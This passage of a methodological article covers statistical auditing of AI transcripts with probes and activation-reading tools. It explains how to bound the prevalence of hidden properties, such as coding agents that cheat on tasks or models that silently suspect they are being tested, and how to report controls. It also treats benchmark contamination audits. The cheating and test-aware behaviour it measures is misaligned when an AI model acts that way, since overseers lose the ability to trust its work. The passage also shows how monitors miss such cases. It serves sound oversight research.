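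These scores show which tool is more accurate, but not how much their successes overlap. If one tool flags 40 transcripts and the other flags 15, they could have anywhere from 0 to 15 in common, so together they could flag between 40 and 55 different transcripts.

Researchers have also compared readouts on transcripts of coding agents, some of which had cheated on their tasks. They asked small Qwen and Gemma models whether the agent had cheated, and compared each model's answer with its written reasoning, its activations and NLA texts about those activations. Probes recovered the most unstated knowledge of the cheating overall. Classifiers trained on the NLA texts usually did better than the model's direct answer but worse than the probes. The written reasoning corrected more of the NLA's errors than the NLA corrected in the reasoning, but each caught some cases that the other missed, so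 counting the cases that either one caught would find more than using one alone.

Part of the NLA's disadvantage came from the model that graded its texts. At ordinary positions in the transcripts, a very small language model grading the texts did little better than chance, while larger models from the same family recovered more. When the probe flags a case and the NLA doesn't, the grader may therefore have failed to recover the property from the NLA's text.

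### Whether the probe detects the property

Treating the probe's extra flags as NLA misses assumes that the probe detects the property itself. But a probe learns from labelled examples, and it may learn to predict the label from something else. If every "test" example in its training set is a multiple-choice question, the probe can succeed by recognising the format. The 30 transcripts that only the probe flagged might then contain no suspicion, in which case the NLA would not have missed anything in them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, states that high probe accuracy means a property is decodable, which is a correlational claim and weaker than a claim about what the model computes.

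*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) addressed one version of this problem, which is that a powerful probe might learn a task by itself instead of revealing what the network had learned. As a control, Hewitt and Liang gave each word an arbitrary label, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's label. They called a probe selective if it did well on the real task and badly on the control.

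An auditor could do the same by giving each benchmark or prompt template a random label and training a second probe on those labels. If the second probe predicts the random labels of new transcripts almost as well as the first predicts suspicion, the first may only be recognising templates. Chalnev reports no control task, so the probe that scored perfectly on first digits might have memorised the answers. There are few distinct small multiplication problems, and a probe with thousands of weights could do this if the same problems appear in training and testing.

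A probe can be selective, as measured by a control task, and still detect the wrong property. For example, the network may represent the format of a question, and a probe could read that representation without memorising anything. Denamganaï cites deception probes that separated honest from deceptive responses almost perfectly but also partly fired on scenarios that were merely about deception.

A more recent control measures what the probe adds to the visible text. Denamganaï recounts that Parrack and colleagues (2025) compared a monitor given a probe's scores with the same monitor without them. The scores improved the monitor only weakly, and they made it worse on the one dataset where the text itself was enough to determine whether a statement was true. A small improvement means that the probe provides little independent evidence of what the model represents, though it doesn't prove that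 the probe's flags are false.

Denamganaï proposes a stricter test in which the model is steered into two different internal states while it processes the same transcript. Neither a probe nor an NLA could use the text to tell the states apart, so the auditor could compare their misses on equal terms. The researcher would need separate evidence that the steering produced the intended state, for example from how the model continues the text. Steering may also produce activations unlike those in the NLA's training, which would make the NLA look less sensitive than it is on ordinary transcripts.

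The most direct check on the 30 disputed transcripts is to run the probe on negative controls with the same formatting but no reason for suspicion. If the probe flags 3% of those controls, false positives alone could explain all 30.

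## How to report the estimate

Unless the auditor publishes the control counts next to the flags, readers can't check whether false positives explain the probe's 30 extra flags. Medicine has had the same problem with reports on diagnostic tests, which often left out how patients were recruited. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items that every report of such a study should include.

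Most of the list applies to an audit, including how the researchers selected participants, whether they set the cut-offs in advance, how they handled missing or unclear results, what the people reading the test already knew, and how precise the estimates are. But authors also have to cross-tabulate the test results against a reference standard, the best available method of establishing who has the disease. An auditor can do this only for the controls because, as Šekrst and Geld point out, the only ground truth for hidden objectives and strategic deception is what researchers plant. An audit report therefore also needs to state the assumption that connects sensitivity on planted content to sensitivity on the hidden property.

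A checklist doesn't guarantee full reporting. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* found that 74 studies of ultrasound in acute care reported an average of 19.7 of the checklist's 30 items. An auditor with room for only a few items should put the raw counts first, because readers can calculate the bounds from them.

### Sampling, decision rule and counts

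The report should name the unit, the collection the units came from, and how the auditor sampled them. It should also give the number excluded at each step. If the auditor drew 600 transcripts and dropped 100 because they were too long to process, the result applies only to transcripts short enough to process.

The decision rule includes the layer, the tokens, the grader's instructions and the cut-off, and the report should state when the auditor fixed each of them. In the worked audit, the lower bound is too high at most 5% of the time. If an auditor tries ten rules and publishes the highest bound, it could be too high up to 40% of the time, if the rules' errors are independent. Bossuyt and colleagues ask authors to separate cut-offs chosen in advance from exploratory ones. An auditor can still report an exploratory rule, but should test it on new transcripts before using it for a bound.

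A percentage alone doesn't show the sample size. A detection rate of 2.4% could come from 12 of 500 transcripts or from 3 of 125. If the detector flags none of 400 negative controls, the lower bound is 0.33% for 12 of 500 and zero for 3 of 125.

The counts should include units that the instrument couldn't process. Bazzani and Mossing passed about 4% of the NLA's texts to a newer model in their injected-concept test because Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to judge them. If a grader refused 4% of the 500 transcripts in the worked audit, the 20 missing results would outnumber the 12 flags. It is safest to count missing results as unflagged for the lower limit and as flagged for the upper limit. With 32 possible flags instead of 12, the audit's upper limit would rise from 19.6% to about 42%.

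### Grader agreement and controls

A single agreement figure is weak evidence that a grader is accurate when positive texts are rare. If only six of the 186 texts in the Claude Opus 4.6 study had been positive, a grader that answered "no" every time would also have reached 97% agreement. The report should give agreement separately for texts that people judged positive and texts they judged negative. It should also state whether the grader could distinguish audited transcripts from controls.

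For negative controls, the auditor should report the number of flags, the number of controls and where the controls came from. A single figure for all the controls can hide a cluster of false positives. When Blasi Núñez and colleagues used an NLA to recover secret words from Qwen2.5-7B, it produced any particular wrong word less than 2% of the time in most cases. But on several of the test models, it produced "snow" when the secret was a different word, in one case 12.6% of the time. An auditor looking for "snow" would need that figure rather than the average.

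Positive controls need the same breakdown. On one set of seven models, the NLA that Blasi Núñez and colleagues trained named the correct word 38.4% of the time on average, but it rarely recovered "flag" or "flame". In Bersia and Gaintseva's activation oracle tests, "flag" was the easiest of five words for the refusing copies on hint prompts. So an auditor can't assume that content easy for one tool will be easy for another.

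The report should also give evidence that the activations for each type of control contained the information the NLA was meant to recover. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that Qwen3-8B's activations hold little information about a blogger's age, partly because even Claude Opus 4.8 is much worse at inferring age from the text than at inferring historical period or native language. A low recovery rate for age would therefore be weak evidence that the NLA misses information that is present.

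*Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* describes STARD-AI, which extends the medical reporting checklist to diagnostic AI systems and adds items on where the data came from and how it was labelled. These items also suit an audit, because researchers often write the control transcripts themselves or have a language model write them.

### The bounds and the corrected estimate

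The auditor calculates the remaining items from the counts:

- The lower bound needs a confidence level. In the worked audit it is 0.33% when each end of the range has 95% confidence, and 0.04% when both ends together do.
- If the report gives no upper limit, readers will supply their own, and some will use the detection rate. An auditor who can't calculate one should write that the audit doesn't rule out any higher prevalence.
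- The corrected estimate depends on a value for sensitivity that nobody has measured on natural cases, so the assumed value belongs in the same sentence as the estimate.

### The worked audit as a table and a paragraph

The table below adds invented details to the audit that flagged 12 of 500 transcripts. The hidden property is now an unstated suspicion of being tested. The 100 positive controls are coding transcripts in which the researchers injected this suspicion, 50 at full strength and 50 at half strength.

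| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Sample | 500 transcripts, drawn at random from 10,000 coding sessions in March |
| Decision rule | At least 1 of 50 texts graded positive; fixed before the audit |
| Flagged | 12 of 500 (2.4%); none missing |
| Grader agreement with people | 48 of 50 positive texts, 149 of 150 negative texts |
| Matched negative controls flagged | 0 of 400 |
| Positive controls recovered, full strength | 22 of 50 (44%) |
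| Positive controls recovered, half strength | 8 of 50 (16%) |
| Lower bound on prevalence | 0.33% |
| Upper limit on prevalence | 19.6% using all positive controls; 58% using only the half-strength ones |
| Corrected estimate | 8% if sensitivity is 30%; 15% if it is 16% |

A paragraph for the report's summary could read:

> The instrument flagged 12 of 500 randomly drawn coding transcripts (2.4%) for an unstated suspicion of being tested, and none of 400 matched transcripts without grounds for suspicion. Allowing for sampling error and false positives, at least 0.3% of the 10,000 sessions contain such a suspicion. The instrument detected 30 of 100 injected suspicions. If it detects natural suspicions equally often, the estimate is 8% and the upper limit is 20%. If it detects them only as often as half-strength injections (8 of 50), the estimate is 15% and the upper limit is 58%. If natural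 suspicions are weaker still, or of a kind the instrument can't detect, the audit gives no upper limit. Each limit is a separate 95% confidence limit. The auditors fixed the decision rule before running the instrument on any of the 500 transcripts.

The lower bound comes before the corrected estimate because it doesn't depend on any value for sensitivity.

### Three faulty versions

The sentence "The property occurs in 2.4% of transcripts" treats the detection rate as the prevalence, which would be correct only if false positives and misses canceled out. The control results don't support that assumption, because the detector missed 70 of the 100 planted suspicions and flagged none of the negative controls. The sentence also leaves out the sampling frame, so a reader might apply the figure to conversations or to another model.

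An auditor who writes that the property is rare is treating the 488 unflagged transcripts as free of it. The counts are compatible with a prevalence of one in five, even if the instrument finds natural suspicions as often as planted ones. If "rare" means below 5%, the auditor would have to show that sensitivity is at least 83%, because the upper limit on the detection rate is 4.15%. With 100 suitable positive controls, the instrument would need to recover at least 91, and it recovered 30.

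The misses on planted content show that the detector could have missed natural cases too, but not that there were many to miss. They therefore don't justify writing "The true rate is far higher," even though that sounds more careful because it acknowledges the misses. If natural suspicions are easier to detect than planted ones, the audit's optimistic estimate of 2% prevalence could still be correct. An author who thinks the rate is far higher should report 8% and defend the 30% sensitivity it assumes.

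### The objection to "at least"

Critics can object that reporting a lower bound protects an author from being wrong. "At least 0.3%" is true whether the prevalence is 0.4% or 90%. An author can therefore let readers imagine an alarming figure without defending it, and a critic can't disprove that figure by auditing more transcripts with the same instrument. Bossuyt and colleagues worry that medical authors who start without a specific hypothesis may similarly put a favourable "spin" on their conclusions.

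The objection holds for the implied figure but not for the lower bound, which a critic can refute by finding more false positives. The author can make this easier by stating in advance which result would lower the bound. In the worked audit, the author could write that the bound falls to zero if the instrument flags 16 or more of 2,000 new matched controls. Anyone with access to the instrument could then run that test.

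Publishing the upper limit and the control results removes most of the insinuation that the true rate is much higher than the measured one. A range of "between 0.3% and 20%" doesn't lead readers to imagine 60%, and a critic who thinks 20% is too high can build more realistic controls and show that the detector recovers more of them. If the detector had recovered 91 of 100 planted suspicions instead of 30, the upper limit would have been 5% and the corrected estimate 2.6%.

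The objection still applies when no upper limit is available. In that case, the author has to add that the audit provides no evidence for any particular figure above the bound. Some readers will still take "at least 0.3%" as a hint that the problem is large, so a headline should not use the bound alone.

### What the audit could have detected

An auditor can get a reassuring result just by using a weak detector. Researchers who study benchmark contamination, in which test questions leak into a model's training data, have begun to report how often their audits detect effects they planted themselves.

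Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, compare a model's accuracy on the published wording of a question with its accuracy on new wordings of the same question. Higher accuracy on the published wording suggests that the model has seen it. Since a rewritten question may be harder, they make the same comparison on control questions that were never public. Under their full rule, they claim that a model has an advantage on the published wording only if the gap is clearly above zero, and remains so after allowing for both the gap on the controls and a margin of two percentage points. By this rule, none of the five open models they audited showed an advantage on 200 questions from either of two benchmarks.

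They then simulated audits in which the published wording gave a ten-point advantage. The table shows how often each rule detected it.

| Rule | GSM8K (mathematics) | ARC-Challenge (science) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap above zero, ignoring the controls | 96% | 100% |
| Full rule | 5% | 11% |

When no advantage was planted, the full rule produced a false claim in at most 0.4% of simulated audits. But it misses most ten-point advantages, so Opoku and Banahene conclude that their negative results exclude only very large advantages. Auditing 800 questions with 200 controls would raise the detection rates to 58% and 87%. Opoku and Banahene recommend that auditors publish the detection rate of their claim rule with every audit.

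They found a second weakness, which more questions wouldn't fix, by fine-tuning four small models on leaked questions. Relative to questions that hadn't leaked, accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. The audit measures only the difference between these gains, about 6 points. Simulations that add an advantage only on the published wording can't reveal that the audit misses the gain on paraphrases, so an auditor needs positive controls like these fine-tuned models as well as a power calculation.

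In the worked audit, when the instrument flags none of the 400 negative controls, the lower bound is above zero only if it flags at least 10 of the 500 transcripts. With a sensitivity of 30% and no false positives, it would flag that many in about 0.1% of audits if the prevalence were 2%, in 22% if it were 5%, and in 93% if it were 10%. An audit of this size would therefore usually fail to establish that a property exists when 5% of transcripts have it.

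Simulating the actual decision rule is safer than relying on a formula. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, start from a standard approximation for the smallest contaminated share that an audit of m questions will detect 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate:

α ≈ 2.49 / (e√m).

Here e is the difference between the detector's average scores on leaked and clean questions, divided by the standard deviation of its scores on clean ones. With e = 1 and 500 questions, the smallest detectable share is about 11%. The formula was inaccurate at the small sample sizes it produced. In nine tests on small models, sample sizes meant to give an 80% detection rate gave rates between 1% and 74%. When Shihab and colleagues chose the sample size by simulating their actual test, the detection rate was between 78.5% and 92% in eight of the nine cases. In the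 ninth, the simulations never reached the target, so the procedure gave no sample size.

### "Not found" and "not measurable"

A result of "not measurable" differs from "not found". An auditor can report "not found" if the instrument recovers suitable positive controls but flags nothing in the audited transcripts. That result comes with an upper limit on the property's prevalence. If the instrument recovers almost none of the controls, or if nobody can build controls for the property, the result is "not measurable", and any prevalence remains possible.

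| Flagged | Positive controls recovered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 500 | 30 of 100 | Not found; prevalence at most 3.5% if the controls are a fair match |
| 0 of 500 | 2 of 100 | Not measurable; no upper limit |
| 0 of 500 | None built | Not measurable; no upper limit |

A table of detection rates would show all three audits as "0%". *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by labelling conditions "unmeasured" rather than "not decoded" when its probe could not validly read them. Ferrara's finding that models failed to report changes to their own activations is a measured negative, because a probe and a specially trained model both passed the positive controls.

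A positive control can fail for reasons other than an insensitive instrument. Opoku and Banahene tried to contaminate a small model with science questions from ARC-Challenge. They had required in advance that accuracy on the leaked questions rise by at least 5 points relative to the others, but it fell by 22. The model had learned to prefer whichever answer was listed first, while the scoring method compared the texts of the answers without listing them. They reported that the experiment didn't show whether their audit would detect a leak.

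They then changed the format of the leaked questions, and the model gained 49 points on them. The audit's gap was −2 points, so this time it missed contamination that was certainly there. In the first experiment there was nothing for the audit to find, so an auditor who counted that result as a miss would have reached the right conclusion about the audit by luck.

A lower bound of zero also needs a label, because the property may still be present. Shihab and colleagues derived a lower bound on the contaminated share of a benchmark that makes few assumptions about how the scores are distributed. In tests with 512 audited questions, the bound never rose above zero, even when they had planted contamination. They estimate that certifying a contaminated share of 10% to 20% would take groups of 3,500 to 79,000 questions. They consider a bound above zero trustworthy but a bound of zero uninformative.

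Counting unmeasured groups as zeros distorts an overall rate. Suppose an auditor examines ten kinds of task, with equal numbers of transcripts for each. The detector flags 3% of transcripts on six of them and finds none of the positive controls on the other four. Entering zeros for those four gives an overall detection rate of 1.8%. After subtracting false positives, that figure can still support a lower bound for the whole collection. But every transcript in the four unmeasured groups might have the property, so the upper bound can't be below 40%.
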